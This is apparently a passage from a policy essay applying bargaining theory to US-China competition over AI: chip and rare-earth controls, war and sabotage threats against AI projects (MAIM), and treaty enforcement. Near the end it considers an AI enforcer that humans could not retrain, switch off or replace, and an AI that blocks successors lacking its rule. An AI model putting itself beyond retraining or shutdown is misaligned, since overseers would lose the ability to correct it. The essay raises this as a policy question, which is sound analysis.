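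China gives up little income by withholding rare earths. The missing American imports come to 57.5 tonnes a month, which would be worth only about $690 million a year even at $1,000 a kilogram, more than most rare earths cost. The larger cost is the loss of future customers. In the week of the 2025 truce, the United States signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. India is paying for factories that should make 6,000 tonnes of magnets a year. But such projects take time. The American producer MP Materials plans to open its largest magnet factory in 2028, so China's leverage will probably last for several more years.

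American chip controls work more slowly than China's rare-earth controls, and their effect is harder to measure. McGuire's estimate that China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year suggests the harm is large. Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. But the best Chinese models trail American ones by only three to eight months, which suggests the controls have so far hurt China's models less than its chip supply.

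Part of the reason may be that Chinese companies can also get computing power by renting chips abroad, which the November restrictions are meant to prevent, or by buying smuggled ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

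The controls have sometimes been expensive for the United States. When Washington blocked H20 chip sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, more than ten times the yearly value of the missing rare-earth shipments. The China Focus essay adds that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States. Most of that income comes from chips that the controls do not cover, so it is a better guide to what Beijing could take away in retaliation than to what the controls cost.

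By 2026, withholding a chip like the H200 did less damage than before, because China was hardly buying any. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. But around the time of the May summit, Asia Times reported that Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was urging companies to use Chinese chips. In November, Bessent still saw few orders.

Beijing may be accepting worse chips now to depend less on the United States later, which would lower *h* in future disputes. It may also want to look less dependent than it is. Chinese companies use rented American chips, which suggests that they still want the hardware.

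These losses have no common unit, so nobody can put a number on (*h* − *c*)/2 for either country, but the losses can be roughly ranked for short negotiations. China can cause shortages within weeks with little harm to itself, while American chip controls do most of their harm over years. The shortages therefore put more pressure than the chip controls on a government that has to renew a truce every few months. Over a decade the ranking could reverse, if buyers found other sources of rare earths before China learned to make competitive chips.

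### Did the terms follow the larger threat?

The best evidence that China's rare-earth controls won concessions comes from July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly connected this to magnets. Three months later, China threatened wider mineral controls, and Washington then suspended its ownership rule. Washington extended the truce in September 2026 even though rare-earth imports were still about 75 percent below their earlier level. China seems to have received more of what it wanted on both minerals and chips than it would have without its controls.

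But how much China gained depends on the starting point. Much of what it won was relief from measures that Washington had introduced in 2025, and under the truce it still faced a 10 percent reciprocal tariff that had not existed at the start of that year. China also gave up its own retaliatory tariffs and agreed to buy American crops. The result looks partly like the case in Nash's model in which two strong threats cancel out. Trump said in Shenzhen that the two countries had split their tariffs "in a very fair way" (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*), but he would have had reason to say so whichever side had done better.

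The China Focus essay suggests why American pressure achieved less, using three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must depend on the country applying the pressure more than that country depends on the target, it must have no easy substitute, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. China's threat in October 2025 came closer to meeting all three. American factories could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths, and Beijing was asking Washington to suspend a rule that was about a month old. Through its chip controls, by contrast, Washington was in effect asking China to accept American dominance in a technology that Beijing considers vital.

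There is less evidence that the controls gave either side leverage over AI terms. If either government had been trading relief from export controls for AI commitments, the commitments should have come when controls were loosened. They came later, and the broadest one came just after Washington tightened its controls.

| Meeting | Export controls | AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | Both governments suspended their newest controls | Nothing announced |
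| Beijing, May 2026 | No new controls announced | China alone announced a dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | Truce extended by two months | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | US had tightened chip controls three days earlier | Human involvement in military decisions; undefined "minimum guardrails" |

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI, which also suggests that he saw it as separate from the dispute over chips. The published texts list the AI dialogue and the truce together without making one depend on the other. An undisclosed trade is still possible. Washington may have accepted an AI dialogue in September partly because Xi wanted one and it was a smaller concession than a tariff cut.

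China may have used its leverage for goals other than limits on AI. Asia Times reported that Xi's top priorities in May were to rebuild relations and prevent heavy American tariffs from returning in November. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) similarly describes Beijing as wanting to extend the truce and head off new export controls. A threat can win only one set of concessions at a time, so a government that uses it to get lower tariffs has less leverage left to negotiate limits on AI.

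### Other explanations

The AI agreements may have come more from a shared fear of accidents than from either side's leverage. Both countries benefit if a warning about a dangerous model arrives in time, and neither gives up an advantage by answering the call. The China Focus essay argues that this makes an incident channel self-enforcing. Nash's formula is of little use in analyzing such a channel, because the two sides have hardly anything to divide. A cap on training, however, would affect who leads, so the 2026 summits are weak evidence about how states would bargain over one.

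Domestic politics explains some of the trade terms. Soybeans, beef and coal matter to voters whom Trump needed in a midterm election year, and tariffs risk raising prices at home. The theory partly accounts for these pressures, because a government that is hurt politically by its own tariffs has a higher *c*. Domestic pressures also conflicted, and ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) noted that many Republicans had expected Trump to put pressure on Xi in September.

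Good relations between the two leaders may have helped keep the truce, and AP described Trump as remarkably warm towards Xi at the September summit. But they were equally friendly in May, when Washington announced nothing on AI, and in November, when it tightened the chip controls. Personal diplomacy may be a better explanation of why the talks continued than of what each side got from them.

The published terms would be misleading if either side also made concessions on other issues. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip", and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). Other officials said policy towards Taiwan had not changed. But if the delay was a US concession for the truce, China gained more than the tariff figures show.

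Nobody can work out how much each threat contributed, because the two countries were dealing with many issues at once and nobody can observe what they would have signed in 2025 if China had sold rare earths freely. The July exchange of chips for magnets is the most useful episode, because an official named both halves of it. It supports the claim that a follower with a good threat can win concessions from a leader, even on chips. But it doesn't show how large those concessions could be, or whether such a threat would work for a demand as serious as a halt to frontier AI.

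### Should Washington trade away its chip controls?

American officials disagree about how far to restrict chips. According to IANS's summary of a New York Times report, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader limits, while Lutnick wanted a softer approach. Some advocates of a tougher policy feared Trump would offer to reverse the November restrictions in his talks with Xi. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said a belief that "he can get the deal nobody else can get" often impeded Trump. After Shenzhen, however, Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy.

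Opponents of a trade make the strong point that Washington cannot take back a chip once China has it, but China can stop issuing rare-earth licences at any time. Import figures after the 2025 truce show how little a promised licence may deliver. China's hold over rare earths should also weaken as new mines and factories open, so Washington would be giving up a lasting advantage to escape a temporary problem. Bessent also argues for keeping the US lead, which he considers the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

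Supporters of looser controls question how large an advantage the controls protect. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents almost the whole American chip industry by revenue, warned in 2023 that export controls risked harming the industry without improving national security. Controls also encourage China to build its own chips, which will eventually make American chips less valuable as a concession. On this view, Washington should sell its chips or bargain with them while Beijing still wants them. The shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 suggests that this opportunity has already partly passed.

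China will not make concessions to remove a control that it expects Washington to keep permanently. Such a control still lowers China's no-deal payoff, which helps the United States under Nash's formula. But if Washington refused to relax any controls, it would have to compensate China in some other way or risk having no deal.

Much depends on what Washington would get in return. Chips sold for soybeans or magnets would go to a rival in an unrestricted race. In the running example, with illustrative numbers, suppose a supply of chips is worth 15 units to F but lowers L's payoff by 25 in that race. The sale would leave the two states 10 units worse off in total, and L would do better to offer F almost anything else. If both states had already capped their training runs and inspectors were counting the chips, the same sale might lower L's payoff by only 8 units, for a combined gain of 7.

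So trading chip controls for limits on AI is easier to justify than trading them for minerals, as Washington did in July 2025. But the justification depends on inspections that neither government has yet agreed to. Dodge and Hochberg, who think verification is almost impossible, would expect L to lose the full 25 from the sale.

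## What bargaining power does military force give?

An embargo is unlikely to make L stop its most advanced AI work, so F might consider force. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, set out the standard model of how the prospect of war affects a bargain. Fearon wanted to explain why states fight at all, given that war always destroys something. Two states that expect the same result from a war could agree on that result in advance and keep what the war would have destroyed.

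### War as the threat point

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A *a* and B *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer an agreement to war if it gives A a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Suppose that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.2. A then expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.2, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.8. If war is the threat point, the Nash solution gives each side its expected payoff from war plus half of the 0.3 that the war would destroy, so A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35.

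In general, A gets

*p* + (*b* − *a*)/2.

This is the earlier rule for embargoes, with losses from war in place of losses from an embargo. A gets the share it would win on average, plus half the amount by which war would hurt B more than A. As before, a loss that both sides suffer equally does not change the terms.

The bargaining range exists as long as the leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide what is in dispute. Fearon thinks states can divide almost anything, because they can add money or other issues to the deal. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Being first to superintelligence looks harder to divide. The Spanish throne was similar, and the dispute over it led to the Franco-Prussian War because only one prince could have it. But two states could still share the benefits of superintelligence, or agree that neither will build it.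 Fearon traces wars between rational states mainly to private information and to commitment problems, in which one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its power later.

### The gap between power and possession

While talks last, each side keeps what it already has. A state can get its war payoff only by breaking off the talks, so war is closer to an outside option than to an interim payoff. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) therefore adds the option of war to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers.

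Suppose A already holds 0.55 of the territory. A war would give it only 0.5, so B can ignore A's threats and the division stays as it is. If A held 0.3, it would gain by fighting, so B would have to concede enough to bring A up to 0.5. In both cases, A ends up with less than the 0.65 that it gets when war is the threat point. Powell calls a state *dissatisfied* if it would do better by fighting than by bargaining without the option of war. Because war reduces the two states' combined payoff, at most one of them can be dissatisfied.

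War can break out in Powell's model because neither side knows the other's cost of fighting. Suppose B knows only that war would cost A between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. B's own cost is still 0.2, and A still has a 60 percent chance of winning.

| A's existing share | B's best offer to A | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
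| 0.3 | 0.5 | 25% |

War is impossible when A's share matches its chance of winning, and the risk grows, up to a limit, as the gap between them widens. B could always avoid war by offering 0.6, but it prefers to offer less and accept some risk. This result contradicts both the older view that war is least likely when two states are equally strong and the older view that it is least likely when one is much stronger. Powell cites three statistical studies of the question, each of which reached a different answer.

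On Powell's account, AI could increase the risk of war by shifting military power faster than states can renegotiate borders, alliances and trade rules. Equal progress in two rival countries would leave the balance of military power between them unchanged, even if it produced new weapons.

### What nuclear weapons rule out

Fearon measures the losses from a war relative to what the winner stands to gain, so the same war counts as a far greater loss in a small dispute than in a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that L and F would each lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. Neither would start one to get more of the 100 units that a treaty offers, and each knows this about the other. Even if Nash's umpire could force them to carry out threats of nuclear war, their equal losses would cancel out and leave the treaty's terms unchanged.

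Nuclear weapons are much better at protecting a state's vital interests than at forcing another state to make concessions. In his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make North Korea give up its weapons programme.

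Nuclear states can still take actions that carry some risk of nuclear war. Fearon compares this kind of contest to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk, and conventional war to a wrestling match. To win a concession worth 5 units, F should accept at most a 0.5 percent risk of a war in which it would lose 1,000 units. L would lose the same 5 units by conceding, so it should accept the same risk, and neither side has an advantage. But if F thought its survival was at stake and valued that at 300 units, it would accept a 30 percent risk, and L's larger economy and better AI would not help L outbid it.

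Attacks below some level of violence carry little risk of a nuclear response. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Kreps volume, puts subtle or ambiguous attacks on AI projects in this category, though even the attacker may not know exactly where the limit is. A state that expects to keep its attack secret is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But a secret attack is a poor way to win concessions, because the victim does not know whose demands to meet.

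Fearon doubts that AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete. Disarming a nuclear rival would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, and the rival could respond with decoys and command systems cut off from outside networks. If he is right, a government that loses the AI race will still be safe from conquest, and the winner will have limited power to coerce it. His argument is convincing for a rival that has time to adapt. Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe is just as important, because a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

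### Threatening the project itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten limited attacks to deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state raced to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to race. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against its critics, arguing that states will want to sabotage such projects in any case and that clear rules would make the sabotage less dangerous.

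The threat works only if states can detect a dangerous project, disable it, and keep the attack from growing into a war.

The project may be hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed far less infrastructure than American models. A state could also mistake a large commercial cloud service for a secret project. Suppose F thinks there is a 5 percent chance that L is close to superintelligence, and F's intelligence services would raise the alarm 90 percent of the time if L were close and 10 percent of the time if L were not. After an alarm, the chance that L was close would still be only about 32 percent.

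Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat fully automated AI research as the line a rival must not cross. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and that little time may be left once research is fully automated. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to make the threat.

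Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would be hard to observe, with or without their scheme. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They add that vague lines can deter, since no state has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response. These are reasonable points about deterrence, but a vague line is less useful in a negotiation because L cannot promise to stay behind one that neither side can locate. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which inspectors could check.

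Critics also doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, and their hardware is spread over many sites. MIRI says that even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but never stopped. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

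Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope it isn't sabotaged. This is a serious objection to simply demanding that a state stop, but a weaker one in treaty talks, where a state that stops gets something in return.

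In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that current projects are vulnerable because they rely on huge data centres and a fragile supply of chips, and their security is lax. Protecting them would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. They also think sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a rival or steered it towards safer methods. But these weaknesses may not last. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become so hard to sabotage that missile strikes are the only threat left, deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

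The risk of escalation worries the critics most. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts the scheme with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that triggers a response is unmistakable. Rehman and his colleagues at RAND fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. AI Frontiers describes how this could lead to war if each government expects the other to attack as soon as it feels threatened, which gives each a reason to attack first.

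The scheme's defenders would reduce this danger by starting with mild sabotage, so that the two sides could negotiate before anything worse happened. They also want states to discuss their limits in advance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres far from cities. Gradual escalation should prevent some misunderstandings, but it would also give L time to protect or finish its project before F took more damaging steps.

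In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgements, and the second may be too high because, as Mueller points out, China might prefer to let American companies go first and copy their results, in which case sabotaging them would slow China too.

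### What the threat does to treaty terms

In the earlier illustrative race, winning is worth 40 units, losing is worth nothing and L has a 75 percent chance of winning. If F could halt L's project while continuing its own, F would be certain to win. Without a deal, L's payoff would fall from 30 to 0 and F's would rise from 10 to 40. Under a treaty, L's payoff would fall from 60 to 30 and F's would rise from 40 to 70. F would have the stronger bargaining position despite being far behind in AI. L would also have good reason to believe the threat, because F would gain by carrying it out, whereas an embargo hurts the state that imposes it.

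L would probably respond by halting F's project. If neither state could then win, F would lose the 10 units it had expected from the race and L would lose 30. Mueller compares this kind of exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If an umpire enforced the threat, it would raise F's share under an agreement from 40 to 50 units. Without an umpire, L could ignore the threat because F would rather race than carry it out.

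F's fear of losing can make the same threat believable. In the earlier case where F expects L to subjugate it if L wins, losing is worth −40 to F and racing is worth −20. F would therefore do better to halt both projects than to race.

| Value of losing to F | Can F halt L's project? | What happens without a deal | No-deal payoffs (L, F) | Terms (L, F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Race | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |
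| 0 | Yes, but L would retaliate in kind | Race | 30, 10 | 60, 40 |
| −40 | No | Race | 30, −20 | 75, 25 |
| −40 | Yes, but L would retaliate in kind | Both projects halt | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

If F is afraid but cannot halt L's project, it gets only 25 units from a treaty. If it can halt the project, it gets 50, which is more than it would get if it were not afraid. L's lead in AI then gives L no advantage, because both projects would end if the talks failed.

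The risk of nuclear war limits this threat. F gains 20 units by halting both projects, so if it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should act only if it estimates the risk of war at below 2 percent. The threat is also worth much less if the critics are right that sabotage only causes delay. If F did not fear subjugation and could lower L's chance of winning only from 75 to 70 percent, F's terms would improve by 2 units, even if L did not retaliate.

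L would gain 25 units by making its project impossible to halt while F was still afraid. But this would take time, and F would have a reason to attack before L finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore advises states not to protect their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue the opposite, that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. The promises matter because resilience alone would leave F just as frightened, with fewer ways to protect itself short of war.

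### Giving up the power to dominate

L could also remove F's reason for sabotage by convincing F that L would not subjugate the loser. This moves the two states from the bottom row of the table to the second row and improves L's terms from 50 to 60. So once F can halt L's project, L no longer has its earlier reason to seem ruthless.

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, proposes such a strategy for the United States. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because even a war the country was likely to win would be very damaging. They note that the United States made similar choices during the Cold War, sometimes designing its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

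L would not have to remove F's fear of subjugation completely. If F puts the chance that a victorious L would subjugate it at *s*, the race is worth 10 − 30*s* to F, and F prefers racing to halting both projects as long as *s* is below one third. If sabotage also carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, F would prefer racing as long as *s* was below two thirds. L would get slightly better terms by leaving F just under the threshold than by removing all of F's fear, but L could hardly measure it well enough to try this safely.

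The hard part is making F believe such an assurance. Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust these assurances, and say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest give two reasons for doubt. A penalty that looks severe today, such as a damaged reputation, might matter little to a state so powerful that nobody could punish it. A state's intentions can also change, because a new government takes over or because its leaders become more ambitious once they are able to dominate others. A public promise is therefore weak evidence of what a state will do, even if the government making it is sincere.

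Patell and Guest have more hope for what they call *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make domination difficult or impossible instead of merely harmful to the side attempting it. One approach might be to build respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI systems. Delaney suggests that an AI could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. F would also need a way to check that L had built the rule in and had no other AI systems without it.

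Such guarantees could be imperfect and still prevent an attack, because F may be unsure whether AI can give any state that much power. If F thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it can, L can bring *s* down to one third by persuading F that the chance of L holding back is at least one in three. If F is certain that AI can give L that power, the chance of L holding back has to seem at least two in three. A guarantee might not have to last forever, since F may expect to catch up with L eventually.

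## Can retaliation keep an agreement in force?

After L and F have agreed on terms, either may still do better by breaking them. L could train a model above the agreed limit in a hidden data centre, or F could carry on with banned research. No court can stop them, so the agreement holds only if each expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain.

### What it takes to deter cheating

Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the chance that the other side detects it, and *P* the harm the cheater would then suffer. A state complies as long as

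*q* × *P* ≥ *G*.

If cheating is worth 20 units and the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must be at least 40 to deter it. This assumes that the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. If inspectors could undo the gain whenever they caught cheating, the cheater would keep it only half the time, and a penalty of 20 would be enough. These numbers, like all those for L and F, are illustrative.

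The collapse of the agreement is itself a penalty. Under terms of 60 and 40, with a race worth 30 and 10, each state would lose 30 units if they went back to racing. Deterring either state takes a loss of 40, so a further penalty is needed. F's embargo would add 20 units to L's loss, for a total of 50, which is enough to deter L. L's embargo would add only 8 to F's loss, for a total of 38, which is just short of enough to deter F. L could find a stronger threat, or it could raise the chance of detection from 50 to 53 percent. Better inspections can therefore make up for a weak capacity to retaliate.

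A threat that does little to improve a state's terms can still be a good deterrent. The terms depend on the net harm, *h* − *c*, but deterrence depends only on *h*, the cheater's own loss, provided the cheater believes the other side will act. F's threat to cut off all trade would improve F's terms by only 3.5 units, but if F carried it out, L would lose 35 units in addition to its losses from the agreement's collapse. Similarly, a danger that both states fear equally doesn't change the terms but makes the agreement easier to enforce. If each expected to lose a further 25 units in a race, each would lose 55 from a collapse, and neither would need an embargo to deter the other.

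### Why patient states may take longer to agree

Many political scientists have argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats loses the later benefits of cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first bargain over which agreement to enforce, and that caring about the future can make this bargaining harder.

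His model has two possible agreements, and each state holds out for the one it prefers until one of them concedes. The states then carry out the agreement. A state that cheats benefits until the other detects it, after which cooperation ends for good.

The two agreements could be the ones described earlier, a cap on training with chip controls in place (70 for L and 30 for F) and the same cap with the controls lifted (45 and 55). Suppose that a cheater receives payoffs at a rate that would be worth 100 if it lasted forever. A state that gets *u* from the agreement and *d* without one will comply if

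*e*<sup>−*r*Δ</sup> ≥ (100 − *u*) / (100 − *d*),

where *r* is the yearly discount rate and Δ is the number of years it takes the other side to detect cheating and respond.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which both agreements would hold | Average wait before one side concedes, if neither does so at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 7.1 years |
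| 5% | 4.8 years | 14.3 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection lag that the agreements can survive, but it also doubles the wait for a deal. A patient state loses less by holding out and puts more value on the better terms it would enjoy for years afterwards. Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than older theories do. The waits in the table are probably too long, since real governments can propose compromises between two deals. Fearon defends leaving out compromises by arguing that a government may need so much domestic bargaining to produce a new offer that it prefers to wait.

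Lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an agreement with terms of 60 and 40 would hold if cheating were detected within about eight years, while the agreement that lifts the controls would require detection in less than five.

If states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously. This could be why Washington and Beijing have talked about incident channels but not about a cap on training. Their silence may reflect doubts about verification more than a lack of interest.

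Fearon assumes that a cheater goes back to its no-deal payoff once the other side responds. But a state that secretly built superintelligence might become too strong to punish. Retaliation could then keep the agreement in force only if the other side detected the project before it succeeded, however much both states cared about the future.

### When power shifts after signing

A state can also keep all its promises for years and then demand better terms because its position has improved. Suppose F builds its own chip factories after signing, raising its no-deal payoff from 10 to 30. If F then threatened to leave, its payoff under Nash's formula would rise from 40 to 50, and L's would fall from 60 to 50.

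L can foresee this. If its only alternative is a race worth 30, it should sign anyway, because 50 is still better. But suppose L could sabotage the factories while F was building them, and that doing so would be worth 55 to L. This option doesn't affect today's terms, since L already gets 60. Once the factories are finished, however, L can no longer sabotage them and can expect only 50. L may therefore refuse to sign and act first, even though both states would prefer to keep terms of 60 and 40 permanently. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described, since F would have no reason to keep a promise to go on accepting 40.

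*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such failures. Powell measures a side's power by the payoff it can secure on its own, by fighting if necessary. Bargaining must fail if one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from an agreement.

In the example, L can secure 55 by acting now and F can secure 10, so the surplus is 35. If F's power rose by 20, an agreement would still be possible, but F would have to accept 45 afterwards instead of the 50 that Nash's formula would give it. If F's power rose by 40, to 50, F would later accept nothing below 50. L could then expect at most 50, less than the 55 it can secure now, so it would act first whatever F promised.

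Waiting can shift power too. If sabotage works best by surprise, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, Powell's condition implies that even very patient states will fight when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if its rival does.

States may also bargain over sources of power, as Israel and Syria have over the Golan Heights, which give whoever holds them a military advantage. L's chips are similar, because F could use them to demand more later. In Powell's analysis, a series of small concessions need not lead to war, but one that sharply changes the balance of power can. L might safely sell chips a few at a time and still refuse to sell the machines that would let F make its own.

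Inspections do not solve a commitment problem, because neither side is hiding anything. Powell notes that British leaders became more certain of Hitler's aims in the months before war broke out in 1939. They fought because they were unwilling to satisfy those aims, and better information would not have changed that.

### Making a deal last

L and F could write the expected shift into the agreement. Suppose half the value of the deal comes before F catches up and half afterwards. If L gets 70 in the first phase and 50 in the second, it averages 60 and F averages 40. F has no reason to demand new terms in the second phase, because it already gets what it would win from its new position. But this works only if the shift is slow enough. If less than a tenth of the value came in the first phase, L would average less than 55 even if it received everything in that phase, and it would still prefer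 to act first.

They could also exchange concessions in small steps. If L gives F chips worth 20 units all at once, F can gain 20 by keeping them and breaking the agreement. If L delivers them in ten instalments and stops when it detects a breach, F gains about 2 from each instalment it takes before being caught. If the chance of detection is one half per instalment, a penalty of 4 would be enough to deter F from taking an instalment and cheating. Some concessions, such as revealing a secret to inspectors, are harder to divide.

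A clause that requires regular renegotiation lets F ask for more without breaking the agreement. However, L may still have to concede, and the clause may encourage both sides to build up leverage between negotiations. A fixed term makes each round of bargaining less important, so the states have less reason to hold out, but they also have less to lose by cheating near the end.

The most direct remedy is to limit the sources of power, including chip factories and research as well as training runs. If F's no-deal payoff rose only from 10 to 14, L's terms would worsen by 2 units. But F would be giving up the stronger position it had expected and would want something in return.

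### Could AI enforce the agreement?

People within a country can rely on contracts because the state punishes anyone who breaks them. The American states created such an enforcer when they gave a federal government control of military force. Rival great powers have never trusted a world institution with that much power, but AI might eventually give them one they could trust. An AI system that controlled weapons might follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee. Rivals could train it together and hold it in joint custody. It could also examine both sides' secrets and tell each only whether the other was complying. F could then bind its future governments, and L would have less reason to fear F's growth.

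The enforcer is hard to trust because examining a model's trained parameters does not reveal how it will behave, and one side might subtly sabotage the joint training. Forethought considers an American superintelligence that, like the AI Delaney suggested, would refuse to help crush other countries. This refusal would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its data centres. Forethought says that checking all this is more like predicting the winner of a civil war than testing a technical property. It adds that the United States might think it insane to hand over so much control.

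A treaty against superintelligence also cannot rely on a superintelligence to enforce it. Less capable AI systems might be able to enforce it, but nobody has shown that they can. Meanwhile, rapid progress in AI is likely to speed up shifts in power and worsen commitment problems.

### Retaliation in a draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary* condensed in 2026, shows how enforcement might work. It would create a technical body to run inspections and an Executive Council to oversee that body. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed.

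| Subject | Main provision | Effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections (Article X) | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if the council agrees | Either superpower can block an inspection of itself |
| Disputes (Article XI) | An accused state must explain itself within five days; the council can call for sanctions or make it give up AI hardware | Either superpower can block a finding against itself |
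| Protective action (Article XII) | A state may act on credible evidence, with force as a last resort; the others promise no reprisals | Punishment does not need the council's approval |
| Revision (Article XIV) | Amendments need the council's agreement; a review takes place every three years | A rising state cannot force new terms through the formal process |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | A state gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Leaving is worse than never having joined |

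The chance of detection would vary greatly with the kind of cheating. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve medium-sized training runs in writing. A large secret training run would be risky, but a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum to help expose such projects. Undetected research could quickly weaken the controls on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year.

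Since either superpower can veto the council's decisions, the formal procedures are useful mainly against other countries. Between Washington and Beijing, enforcement depends on what each can discover and do alone. Scher and colleagues accept this, and under their proposal each superpower would run its own verification effort and the technical body would have to share all its information with both.

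Article XII would have states try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in an emergency. They could then sabotage an AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A state that did so would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It could not use the action as a pretext for regime change or taking territory.

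The promise of no reprisals is meant to make the threat of punishment more believable by reducing the harm that the punishing state can expect. But a government that had already broken the limits on training would probably break this promise too. It could also claim that the attack was disproportionate, and the council could not settle the dispute if the two superpowers disagreed.

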